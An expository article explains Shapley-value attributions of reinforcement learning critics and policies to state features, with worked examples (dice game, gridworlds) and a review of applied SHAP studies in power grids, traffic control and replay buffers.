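# Shapley-value attributions of reinforcement learning value functions to state features

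## Value functions, Shapley values and the question of where value comes from

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Many such agents also learn a value function, which estimates the reward the agent can expect from a given situation onward. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a rule for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Researchers now use it to divide a value function's output among the features that describe the situation, so that a user can see, for instance, how much a vehicle's speed raises or lowers that output.

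Someone looking at a state's value may want to know which features it depends on and which rewards it comes from. For example, a simulated spacecraft close to the ground may have a low value because of its speed. The low value may come from a likely crash penalty, a large penalty for fuel use, or both, and knowing that speed matters does not show which. Shapley values, as researchers have defined them for reinforcement learning, address the question about features.

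### States, rewards and values

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the standard model of reinforcement learning, which runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent observes a state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$ and gives the agent a reward $R_{t+1}$, which may be negative. A state is a list of features, $S = (S_1, \dots, S_n)$, such as the position, speed and tilt of a spacecraft. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

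The return is the discounted sum of the rewards received from a given moment on:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values give distant rewards less weight. The value function is the expected return from each state under a given policy, $v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi(G_t \mid S_t = s)$. A state's value depends on the policy because the return depends on what the agent does next. For example, a spacecraft at a given height can have very different values under a skilled pilot and a clumsy one.

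Designers often build the reward out of several parts. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated task called Lunar Lander, in which the agent has to land a craft in the middle of a landing zone using little fuel. The agent receives a reward for landing and penalties for crashing and for running its engines. Smaller rewards encourage it to stay upright, slow down, approach the landing zone and touch down on both legs. Each distinct event or term that contributes to the reward is a reward source, and an ordinary agent receives only the sum over all sources.

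### How a critic learns, and what it fails to keep

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent has to estimate a state's value because it observes immediate rewards, while value depends on future rewards. The learned estimate, written $V$ here, is called the critic and is usually a neural network with a single output.

One way to train a critic is to wait until the episode ends, add up the rewards that followed each state, and move $V$ towards that total. This is the Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. In its simplest form, which Sutton and Barto (2018) set out in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, the agent takes one step and then makes the update

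$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\bigl(R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The critic's own estimate for the next state stands in for all the rewards still to come. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual name for this, bootstrapping: updating value estimates from other learned estimates instead of from complete returns.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a drive home from work, treating elapsed minutes as the reward. On leaving the highway, the driver expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects another 10. A temporal-difference learner can already correct the first estimate, because the 10 minutes spent and the 10 predicted add up to 20, which is 5 more than expected. A Monte Carlo learner can compute its error of 8 minutes only when the driver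 gets home, 23 minutes after leaving the highway.

Now put some made-up numbers on the lander. The critic gives 40 for the present state, an engine burn costs 1, and the critic gives 60 for the state that follows. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$:

- target: −1 + 0.9 × 60 = 53
- error: 53 − 40 = 13
- new estimate: 40 + 0.1 × 13 = 41.3

The 60 might be an expected 70 for landing less 10 for fuel, or 100 for landing less 40 for the chance of a crash. The update is 41.3 in both cases because it uses only the total value of the next state. That total was learned in the same way from the state after it, and so on up to the event that produced the reward.

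A Monte Carlo critic also stores only a sum, so bootstrapping is not the only reason the sources of value are lost. But a Monte Carlo learner has the whole list of rewards when it makes its update, and could sort them by source. A temporal-difference learner has only one reward and one estimate, so it cannot do this unless it keeps separate estimates for separate sources.

The same point has a compact algebraic form. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* considers a finite set of states with no discounting and writes the values of all of them at once as

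$$V = r + TV = (I - T)^{-1} r,$$

where $r$ lists the reward at each state and $T$ holds the probabilities of moving from one non-terminal state to another. Each entry of $(I-T)^{-1}$ is the expected number of visits to one state when starting from another. A true value is therefore a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the agent will collect it. The critic approximates the left-hand side. The weights and the separate rewards sit on the right, and many combinations of them produce the same $V$.

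Neuroscientists ran into this limit when they used temporal-difference learning to model dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit the method's success partly to "collapsing learning into a scalar variable", but they also list findings that a single scalar cannot explain. For example, dopamine neurons can respond when a different reward arrives than the one expected, even if the two are similar in size. In response to such findings, several groups have proposed multiple value functions that run in parallel.

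Behavioural experiments suggest why the source of value matters. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes one by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats first learned that a visual cue preceded sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar with a chemical that makes rats ill, but the rats still pressed a lever to see the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in its own right. In an earlier experiment by Rescorla, animals learned that a light preceded food and then that a tone preceded the light. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. Animal brains may well not store value as a critic does, but a critic would behave much like the animals that responded to the tone. If a designer halves the reward for landing, the critic's stored values stay the same until new experience lowers them,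 because the critic does not separately store the part that came from landing.

### Reward provenance

Reward provenance is the missing information: which reward sources a state's value comes from, and in what amounts. It has an exact definition whenever the reward is a weighted sum of sources, $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$. Expectations of sums are sums of expectations, so

$$v^\pi(s) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i^\pi(s),$$

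where $v_i^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of source $i$'s payments alone. MacGlashan and colleagues prove the identity for the values of state–action pairs and note that it carries over to states. The terms of the sum are the provenance. For the lander's 60 they might be +100 from landing and −40 from crashing. A learned estimate of one $v_i^\pi$ is a component critic.

Every term in the definition refers to the same policy $\pi$, which the agent follows to pursue all its rewards together. A craft trained only to save fuel would fly differently and have a different fuel term. The component values don't include the weights, so anyone who has the components can change the weight on fuel and compute the policy's new value without retraining, which is not possible with a single critic.

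The answer to where value comes from also depends on which sources someone chooses to list. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "reward sources" in the sense meant here, but it also splits rewards for purely technical reasons, such as keeping each part positive so that a logarithm can be applied. Such a split is mathematically valid, but a user learns little from it about where value comes from. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) divides rewards more finely than by source, separating each reward component by the time step at which the agent expects to receive it.

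### The Shapley value

Shapley's rule applies to a coalitional game, which consists of a set $F$ of players and a characteristic function $g$. For every subset $C$ of the players, called a coalition, $g(C)$ is the payoff that its members achieve without the rest.

Beechey and colleagues use the example of a 100-member parliament in which parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass a motion and 0 otherwise. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can, since even A with C or B with C has 51 votes. All three together can also pass one.

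A party's Shapley value is the change it makes when the parties join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. The first party to join changes nothing, the second turns a failing vote into a passing one and gets the full credit of 1, and the third adds nothing more. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2/6, or 1/3. The party with two seats therefore has as much voting power as a party with 49.

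In general, the Shapley value of player $i$ is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the players can arrive:

$$\phi_i(g) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(g(C \cup \{i\}) - g(C)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $C$ arrive before $i$. For party C in the parliament, the coalitions {A} and {B} each have weight 1/6 and a marginal contribution of 1. The empty coalition and {A, B} each have weight 1/3 and a marginal contribution of 0. The sum is again 1/3.

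Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to $g(F) - g(\emptyset)$, the payoff with everyone present less the payoff with no one.
- Linearity: if a new game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive equal shares.
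- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.

Nullity does not follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues remark that it does. Splitting the payoff equally among all players satisfies those three axioms, yet it would give a quarter of the power to a fourth party with no seats. The nullity axiom excludes this, and a user relies on it when reading a zero as "this feature did nothing".

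### Why a critic does not yet define a game

The idea of treating features as players came from the study of ordinary prediction models. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a model that predicts a wine's quality from its acidity, pH and alcohol content. The features of one particular wine are the players and the predicted quality is the payoff. Each feature's Shapley value is its contribution to the difference between the prediction for this wine and the prediction with no features known, which is commonly the model's average prediction. The same method attributes value to state features when the input is a state and the model is a critic.

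Parliamentary rules fix the worth of every coalition, but a critic with eight inputs has 256 coalitions of features and an output for only the full set. A neural network cannot leave an input blank, and setting the input to zero does not remove it, because a speed of zero is still a speed. The analyst must therefore choose a removal rule, which defines the critic's output when, for example, the tilt is given but the speed is not. Typical rules average the critic's output over states the agent has visited.

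The choice of rule for handling unknown features can change the attributions. Suppose the critic returns 20 for a lander that is falling fast and tilting badly, and the value with neither feature known is 60. The attributions to speed and tilt must then sum to −40. If a rule gives 20 when only the speed is known and 60 when only the tilt is known, speed receives −40 and tilt receives 0. If another rule gives 20 when either feature alone is known, perhaps because fast falls and bad tilts always occurred together in the visited states, each receives −20. The critic is the same network in both cases, and both attributions satisfy all four axioms, because the axioms constrain only how a game's payoff is divided and not which game is used.

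### SHAP and SVERL

The common software for these calculations is SHAP, a Python package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It works with almost any machine-learning model, and several teams ran it directly on an agent's policy or value function. Beechey and colleagues (2023) objected that these earlier teams had not asked what the resulting numbers mean for an agent that acts. A missing feature may change what the agent does, and hence its return, but running SHAP on a value function keeps the agent's behaviour fixed.

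Their alternative, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), is the main theory in the field. Its 2025 version defines separate games for what the agent does, the return it obtains when it must act without some features (outcome attribution), and the value the critic predicts while behaviour stays unchanged (prediction attribution). *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that each set of Shapley values adds up to the quantity with all features known minus the same quantity with none known.

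The players in all of these games are state features. A game could instead have reward sources as its players, but with the policy held fixed, its Shapley values are trivial. Each source adds its own term $w_i v_i^\pi(s)$ to any coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is that term and no averaging is needed. Calculating it requires the component values, which a critic with a single output does not contain.

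## Attributing the value a critic predicts

SVERL's prediction game extends the critic's estimate from complete states to every coalition of features. To get the estimate for a coalition $C$ in a state $s$, Beechey and colleagues take the states that the agent visits under its policy, keep the ones that match $s$ on the features in $C$, and average the critic's output over them:

$$g_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\, V(s')$$

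Here $s_C$ denotes the values of the features in $C$ in state $s$. The weight $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given that its state has those values. The sum covers all non-terminal states, and those with matching values count in proportion to how often the policy visits them. If $C$ contains every feature, only $s$ matches and the result is $V(s)$. If $C$ is empty, every visited state matches and the result is the critic's average over all of these visits.

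For a small agent, the whole calculation takes four steps:

1. Run the policy and record the states it visits, keeping repeats.
2. Compute the critic's output for each recorded state.
3. For each coalition, average the outputs over the recorded states that match $s$ on that coalition.
4. For each feature, find how much the average changes when the feature joins each coalition that lacks it, and combine the changes with the Shapley weights.

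Beechey and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car that passes two junctions on the way to its destination. The sign at the first junction points right and says 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and says 2 miles. Each move earns a reward of −1 and arriving earns 10, so the first junction has a value of 8 and the second a value of 9. The car is at each junction equally often, so the estimate with no features is 8.5. Either feature alone identifies the junction. At the first junction, the first feature added therefore lowers the estimate by 0.5, to 8, and the second doesn't change it. Averaged over the two orders of adding the features, direction and distance each receive −0.25. At the second junction, each receives +0.25.

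It makes sense that distance gets credit. Direction gets the same credit because, on this route, a sign points right only when the car is far from its destination. In the prediction game, a feature gets credit for the information it carries about the critic's output, whether or not it affects the rewards.

### Why the rule uses an average

Beechey and colleagues justify the average with a short proof. Let $h$ be any rule for guessing the critic's output from the features in $C$ alone. Its mean squared error splits into two parts:

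$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(V(S)-h(S_C))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(V(S)-\mathbb{E}[V(S)\mid S_C])^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[V(S)\mid S_C]-h(S_C))^2\bigr]$$

There is no cross term, because the deviations from the average cancel within each group of matching states. The first part measures how much the critic's output varies among states that match on the known features, and no choice of $h$ can reduce it. The second part is zero when $h$ is the group average, so the average is the guess that minimizes mean squared error. In the road-sign example with no features known, guessing 8.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25, while guessing 8 gives 0.5.

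The ideal output of a network trained on squared error to predict $V(s)$ from a state with some features masked is exactly this average. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* uses this fact to estimate the game for larger agents. However, the proof concerns only closeness to the critic, so if the critic is wrong about a state, the attributions divide up the wrong number.

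By the efficiency axiom, the attributions in a state add up to

$$\sum_i \phi_i = V(s) - \mathbb{E}[V(S)],$$

the critic's output for this state less its average over visited states.

### The dice game

Beechey and colleagues also give an example small enough to work through completely. An episode begins with a random roll of two six-sided dice, and the two faces are the state's features. At each step the agent may re-roll either die, both or neither. The episode then ends with probability one half, and gives a reward of 1 if the dice total 10 or more and 0 otherwise. Rewards are not discounted, and the value function is exact, so critic error does not affect the attributions.

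The paper describes the optimal policy as keeping fives and sixes and re-rolling everything lower. Its numbers come out only with one exception, which is that the agent keeps a 4 that lies beside a 6, because the total is already 10. Under that policy there are four levels of value:

| Dice showing | Value | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| A total of 10 or more | 1.00 | 36% |
| A 6 with a 1, 2 or 3 | 0.67 | 14% |
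| A 5 with a 4 or lower | 0.50 | 21% |
| Both dice 4 or lower | 0.36 | 29% |

A total of 10 or more is worth 1 because the agent leaves the dice alone until the episode ends. With a 3 and a 6, the agent re-rolls the 3. Half of the results (4, 5 and 6) give a winning total. After any other result, the episode is equally likely to end with no reward or continue from a state with the same value. The value $v$ therefore satisfies $v = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 v$, which gives $v = 0.67$.

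Weighting the four values by their share of visits gives an average of 0.66, which is the estimate when neither die is known. If all 36 states counted equally, the average would be 0.55. The weighted average is higher because winning dice stay on the table, so they make up more than a third of visits even though a fair roll wins only 6 times in 36.

Now take state (3,6). If only the second die is known, the matching states are those with a 6 in second place. About 71% of visits to such states have a winning total and the rest have a value of 0.67, so the estimate is 0.90. If only the first die is known to be 3, the estimate is 0.45. With both dice it is 0.67. The attributions follow from the two possible orders:

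| Order | Change from the 3 | Change from the 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 first, then the 6 | 0.45 − 0.66 = −0.21 | 0.67 − 0.45 = +0.22 |
| The 6 first, then the 3 | 0.67 − 0.90 = −0.23 | 0.90 − 0.66 = +0.24 |
| Average | −0.22 | +0.23 |

The two attributions add up to 0.01, the difference between 0.67 and 0.66. This state's value is almost exactly average, but both dice have large attributions because one raises the estimate and the other lowers it by almost as much. In state (1,1), each die alone lowers the estimate to 0.45 and both together lower it to 0.36, so each receives −0.15.

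Beechey and colleagues plotted the attributions for all 36 states and found that a die's attribution is negative exactly when the optimal policy re-rolls that die. This holds even in the exceptional state (4,6), where the agent keeps the 4 and the 4 has a positive attribution. They suggest that prediction attributions might help guide behaviour by identifying features the agent should change, but they leave open how to do this.

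The definition of the game does not guarantee this match, because the calculation never compares actions. The size of an attribution is also a poor guide to how much a choice affects the expected return. The 4 in state (4,6) receives only about +0.01, although re-rolling it would cut the expected return from 1 to 0.67. Dice are also unusually convenient features, since the agent can replace either one without changing the other. At the first junction in the road-sign example, both features have negative attributions even though the car has nothing to correct and is just further from its destination.

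### Departure from the average visited state

Every prediction attribution is relative to the average visited state, so a high-value state's attributions can all be negative if the average value is even higher. This happens at the first junction, which has a value of 8 against an average of 8.5.

In a less obvious example, an agent playing a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind has three guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs, and receives a reward of −1 for each wrong guess. After the guess AA, a clue shows that one letter is correct and in the right place. The clue's prediction attribution is strongly negative, even though it usefully narrows the code to AB or BA. Beechey and colleagues explain that the agent can expect a lower return than it could after a clue of zero, which would have left only one possible code.

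The reference point also hides any contribution to value that is the same in every state. If a designer adds a reward source that raises the value of every state by 100, the critic's outputs and their average all rise by 100, so the attributions don't change. A user who looked only at the attributions could not tell that the new source existed, even if it supplied most of the value.

The average also depends on the policy. After more training, the agent may visit better states more often, which raises the average. A feature's attribution can then fall in a state where the critic's output has not changed. Comparisons of attributions between two agents, or between two stages of training, should therefore include both averages.

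### Summaries over many states

A natural way to summarise a feature's role is to average its attribution over all the states the agent visits. Beechey and colleagues prove that this average is always zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi}\bigl[\phi_i(g_s)\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every feature } i.$$

For any coalition, the estimate in each state is the critic's average value over a group of matching states. Averaging these estimates over all visits gives the critic's overall average, whether or not the coalition includes feature $i$. Adding feature $i$ therefore changes the estimate by zero on average, so the feature's Shapley value, which is a weighted sum of these changes, also averages zero.

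The paper's main text says that the result follows from the efficiency axiom, but efficiency implies only that the sum of all the features' attributions averages to zero. One feature could still average +5 and another −5. The stronger result, that each feature's attribution averages to zero, depends on conditional removal, which averages over matching states. Under marginal removal, which averages over states whether or not they match, only the result for the sum holds in general.

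A zero average therefore does not show that a feature is unimportant. A global summary can instead group the visits by the feature's value and average the attributions within each group, which shows how the critic's output depends on that value. In the dice game, a die showing 1, 2 or 3 has an average attribution of about −0.20. A 4 averages −0.08, a 5 averages +0.11 and a 6 averages +0.23.

Averaging absolute values instead gives about 0.17 for each die. This measures how far a feature typically moves the estimate, but not in which direction.

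A third option is to weight the states differently. If the 36 opening rolls count equally, each die's attribution averages −0.06. This may simply be because opening rolls are worth 0.55 on average and visited states 0.66, and the two dice share the difference. Beechey and colleagues mention other options, such as weighting particularly salient states, but do not test any.

### Critics that score actions

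Many agents learn a Q-function instead of, or as well as, a state-value function. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The prediction game applies directly to Q-functions. Beechey and colleagues defined this version in 2023 by fixing the action and averaging $Q(s',a)$ over the matching states, which gives a separate set of attributions for each action.

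This attribution method was tested on a small grid with four non-terminal squares, where each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and moving north is always best. Moving north has a value of 8 from either square in the lower row and 9 from either square in the upper row, for an average of 8.5. In the lower row, the vertical coordinate receives an attribution of −0.5 and the horizontal coordinate receives 0. But the agent would move north and collect the same return whether or not it knew its vertical coordinate, so the −0.5 reflects only how useful the coordinate is for predicting the return.

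An agent trained by Q-learning normally picks the action with the highest Q-value, so its choice depends on differences between Q-values. Suppose a long queue of cars contributes −30 to the Q-value of one traffic-light setting and −28 to the Q-value of another. The queue may have the largest attribution for both settings, but it changes the difference between their Q-values by only 2. By the linearity axiom, the attributions for $Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$ are the attributions for action $a$ minus those for action $b$. These relate more closely to the agent's preference than the attributions for either action alone.

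### What applied studies computed and how they read it

The first teams to run SHAP on a critic did so before anyone had defined the prediction game. According to Beechey and colleagues, the teams' attributions amount to the Shapley values of that game with marginal removal. The teams generally read them as explanations of the agent's decisions.

An early application was to power grids, where a controller has to respond quickly to emergencies. *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which followed a 2020 conference paper by three of the same authors, used DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, to find which of the agent's inputs mattered for emergency control. Beechey and colleagues (2023) cite both studies as cases of SHAP applied to a state-value function, so their objection to that practice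 covers both. A grid operator could still use the attributions to see which measurements go with a low predicted return, for instance as a warning sign, but they would not show why the controller took a particular action.

Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, trained a deep Q-learning agent to run traffic lights and used SHAP to show the effect of each feature on each action. They present the result as an explanation of the agent's policy. Compared with lights on a fixed timetable, the agent improved travel time by 21.49%, waiting time by 27.97% and speed by 20.87%. These gains are evidence that the controller works, but they don't test whether the attributions are right. The claim to explain the policy is better supported here than it would be for a state-value critic, because a Q-learning agent chooses actions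 by comparing the values that SHAP divides among the features. But the objection about differences still applies, since a feature with a large effect on every action's value may have little effect on which action the agent chooses.

Another group of studies applied SHAP to the replay buffer, the memory of past transitions that a Q-learning agent samples for training. In *Optimizing Deep Q-Learning Experience Replay with SHAP Explanations*, Sullivan and Longo drew states from the buffer, computed SHAP values for the agent's inputs and displayed them as heatmaps, as part of a search for the smallest sufficient buffer. A related journal article, *Explaining Deep Q-Learning Experience Replay with SHapley Additive exPlanations* (2023), concludes that smaller buffers are feasible and recommends SHAP for making the agent's decisions interpretable.

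A replay buffer is a convenient source of states, but it usually holds transitions from older versions of the policy, including exploratory moves. If SHAP also takes its reference states from the buffer, the attributions measure departure from the average stored state, which may differ considerably from the average state the finished agent visits. Changing the buffer size then changes both the agent and the reference point, so two heatmaps can differ for either reason.

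More recent work uses the attributions in training. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with an actor that chooses actions, a critic that estimates state values, and a second critic that estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average. All three are learned with kernel methods, whose output for a new state depends on its similarity to stored states. At each round of training, the algorithm computes Shapley values for the state-value critic and turns them into feature weights. These weights change how the actor measures similarity and adjust the second critic's targets. The state-value critic learns faster than the actor so that the attributions can settle before the policy changes.

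Li and colleagues report higher returns on three continuous-control tasks for a modest increase in running time. One variant, which uses conditional averages, also stayed stable when they perturbed the states. (The abstract and the formulas attach the terms "on-manifold" and "off-manifold" to opposite variants, so anyone who reproduces the method should go by the formulas.)

The algorithm computes how each feature moves the critic's estimate away from its average. This is narrower than the paper's interpretation of the attributions as each feature's influence on the return and as an explanation of the learned policy. The attributions may still be a sensible training signal, since an actor probably benefits from telling apart states that differ in value. The higher returns support this use of the weights, but they would support Shapley values in particular only if weights from a simpler measure,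 such as each feature's correlation with the critic's output, helped less. Any method of this kind also has to avoid averaging the signed attributions over visited states before turning them into weights, because under conditional removal every feature would then get a weight of zero.

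## Attributing the return the agent obtains

In the prediction game, an observer who sees only part of a state estimates the return, while the agent sees the whole state and acts as usual. If the agent itself lost some of its features, it might act differently and collect less reward. Beechey and colleagues measure this loss with the outcome game. They first define how the agent acts in a state when it knows only some of the features, and then work out the return it gets by acting that way.

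### Acting on part of a state

A policy gives action probabilities for complete states only, so it has the same gap as a critic, and Beechey and colleagues fill it in the same way. For a coalition $C$ in state $s$, they take the visited states that match $s$ on the features in $C$ and average the probability of each action over them:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

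Here $\pi(s',a)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s'$, and the weights are the same as in the prediction game. For example, if the known features fit two equally common states, and the agent turns left in one and right in the other, then with only those features it turns left or right with equal probability.

The averages for all the actions add up to 1, so they form a policy. Some of those actions may be impossible in $s$, such as marking an occupied square in Tic-Tac-Toe. Beechey and colleagues set the probabilities of impossible actions to zero and rescale the others.

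The argument for averaging the critic's output also applies to averaging the policy. Among all policies that use only the features in $C$, the averaged policy has the action probabilities closest to the original policy's, by mean squared error. However, the closest imitation of the agent may act poorly on partial information. For example, an agent might correctly turn left in one state and right in another, equally likely state, where a wrong left turn gives a reward of −1 and a wrong right turn gives −100. Without the feature that distinguishes the states, always turning left is best, but the averaged policy still turns right half the time. Outcome attributions therefore measure what this particular agent loses when its policy is averaged over states it can't tell apart. An agent that had learned to act without the feature might lose much less.

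Beechey and colleagues rejected training a new agent on each subset of features as a way to explain an existing agent. Training may fail to converge when the observations no longer determine the state, and if the original policy was poor, a well-trained replacement would reveal little about it. They also rejected replacing absent features with a special "missing" symbol, because a network trained without the symbol would not necessarily treat it as missing information.

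For a fixed action, the averaged probabilities define a game whose Shapley values are the behaviour attributions. These add up to the probability of the action in this state minus its average probability over all visits. In one of the paper's examples, an agent circles a grid of four squares and visits each equally often. Its state consists of the square's number and colour. Squares 3 and 4 are both green, and the agent moves north from square 3 and west from square 4.

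In square 3, with neither feature known, each of the four directions has probability 0.25. Knowing the number alone raises the probability of north to 1, while knowing the colour alone gives north and west 0.5 each. The attributions for moving north are therefore +0.625 for the number and +0.125 for the colour. For moving west, they are −0.375 and +0.125. The colour has a positive attribution for west, even though the agent never moves west from this square, because the agent moves west from the other green square.

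For continuous actions, such as the torque on a motor, the probability of any exact action is usually zero, so Beechey and colleagues average the policy's mean action instead. They give no worked example.

### From actions to return

The second step puts the partial-information policy to work in one state. The agent acts on the features in $C$ whenever it is in $s$, and follows its ordinary policy everywhere else:

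$$\tilde v_s^\pi(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr], \qquad \mu(s_t,a) = \begin{cases} \tilde\pi_s^a(C) & \text{if } s_t = s \\ \pi(s_t,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any change in the return must then come from what the agent does in $s$. The Shapley values of this game are the outcome attributions.

Beechey and colleagues work through a small gridworld with five non-terminal states. Each move gives a reward of −1, including a move into a wall, which leaves the agent where it was. Reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. From state 1 it moves east to state 2, and from there north through states 3 and 4 to the goal. It never visits the fifth state. State 1 therefore accounts for one in seven visits, and states 2, 3 and 4 for two in seven each.

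The features are the coordinates $x$ and $y$. No other visited state shares state 1's $x$ value, but state 2 shares its $y$ value.

In state 1, the agent should go east, and going north runs into a wall. If it goes east with probability $p$ each time, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average. The return from state 2 is 7, so the return from state 1 is $7 - 1/p$:

| Known in state 1 | Matching states | Probability of east | Return |
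|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| $x$ only | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| $y$ only | 1, 2 | 1/3 | 4 |
| Neither | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/7 | 0 |

Adding $x$ raises the return by 6 if $x$ is added first and by 2 if it is added after $y$, so $x$ receives the average, 4. Adding $y$ raises the return by 4 if $y$ is added first and by 0 if it is added after $x$, so $y$ receives 2.

In state 2 the agent should go north, and going east runs into a wall. The return is 7 if the agent knows both coordinates or only $x$, 6.5 if it knows only $y$, and 6.83 if it knows neither. The attributions are +0.33 for $x$ and −0.17 for $y$. The attribution for $y$ is negative because knowing $y$ without $x$ rules out states 3 and 4, where the agent also goes north, but not state 1, where it goes east. This lowers the probability of the correct move from 6/7 to 2/3.

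The same thing can happen in larger tasks. In Taxi, a standard test problem, the agent must collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Beechey and colleagues found in 2023 that the destination had a negative outcome attribution in a state before the pick-up. An agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting is more likely to set off for the destination too early.

### What the size of an outcome attribution depends on

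Outcome attributions add up to the agent's ordinary return from $s$ minus its return when it acts in $s$ without seeing any features. If the policy is optimal, this total can't be negative, because acting differently in $s$ can't improve the return. For a flawed policy it can be negative, since hiding the features may stop the agent from making a mistake.

The baseline depends on the state, so the attributions don't have to average zero over the agent's visits, whereas prediction attributions do. In the gridworld they average 0.71 for $x$ and 0.29 for $y$. Beechey and colleagues point out that such averages can be non-zero, but leave open whether they are useful summaries.

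The words "whenever it is in $s$" matter a great deal, because an agent that walks into the wall in state 1 is back in state 1, still without its coordinates, and has to guess again. If it lacked the features for only a single step, going north by mistake would reduce the return by only 1, and the return would be 5.14 with neither coordinate, 5.33 with $y$ and 6 with $x$. The attribution would fall from 4 to 0.76 for $x$ and from 2 to 0.10 for $y$, so $x$ would count about eight times as much as $y$ instead of twice as much. The official definition is closer to a sensor reading that is permanently missing in that state, while the single-step version is closer to a momentary sensor failure.

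Rare states can also have very large outcome attributions. If state 1 accounted for only 1 visit in 100 and were still the only place where the agent goes east, an agent that didn't know its coordinates would need 100 attempts on average to go east. Its return would be −93, leaving 99 points to divide between $x$ and $y$, even though the grid and the penalty for each mistake would be the same.

The attributions also don't show which reward the agent loses. In this gridworld the agent always reaches the goal eventually, so the difference between 6 and 0 comes entirely from extra step penalties. The total would be the same in a state where missing features reduced the agent's chance of reaching the goal by 60% without adding steps.

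There is a simple link to behaviour attribution when the agent can't return to $s$ and every action is available there. The return for a coalition is then the sum of the action probabilities times the action values, and the linearity axiom gives

$$\phi_i(\tilde v_s^\pi) = \sum_a q^\pi(s,a)\,\phi_i(\tilde\pi_s^a),$$

where $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and following the policy afterwards. A feature's behaviour attributions add up to zero over the actions, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The feature therefore gets outcome credit for moving probability from worse actions to better ones, and none for moving it between equally good ones.

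The behaviour attribution for the best action alone can therefore be misleading. Beechey and colleagues found a gridworld state in which knowing $x$ raised the probability of the best action more than knowing $y$ did, yet the two features had equal outcome attributions. Knowing $x$ also made the worst action more likely.

### Hiding features in every state

A feature may matter a little in many places and not much in any one. The 2023 paper gives the example of road markings for a self-driving car, and suggests that planners might want to know which parts of the car's observations are worth improving. For such questions it defines a global version of the game, in which the agent acts on the features in $C$ in every state:

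$$v_s^{\text{global}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_C$ is the partial-information policy, applied in every state. The Shapley values still depend on the starting state, so a second step averages them over the states that the original policy visits.

In the gridworld, this raises the attribution of $y$ in state 2 from −0.17 to 0. Knowing $y$ still makes the agent more likely to choose the wrong action in state 2, but it later lets the agent identify states 3 and 4, and the gain there exactly offsets the loss.

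The global attributions, averaged over visits, are 0.86 for $x$ and 0.36 for $y$. The paper reports 1.43 and 0.64, which is probably an error, since swapping the visit shares of states 1 and 2 in the final average gives exactly those figures. The conclusion that $x$ matters more holds with either set of figures.

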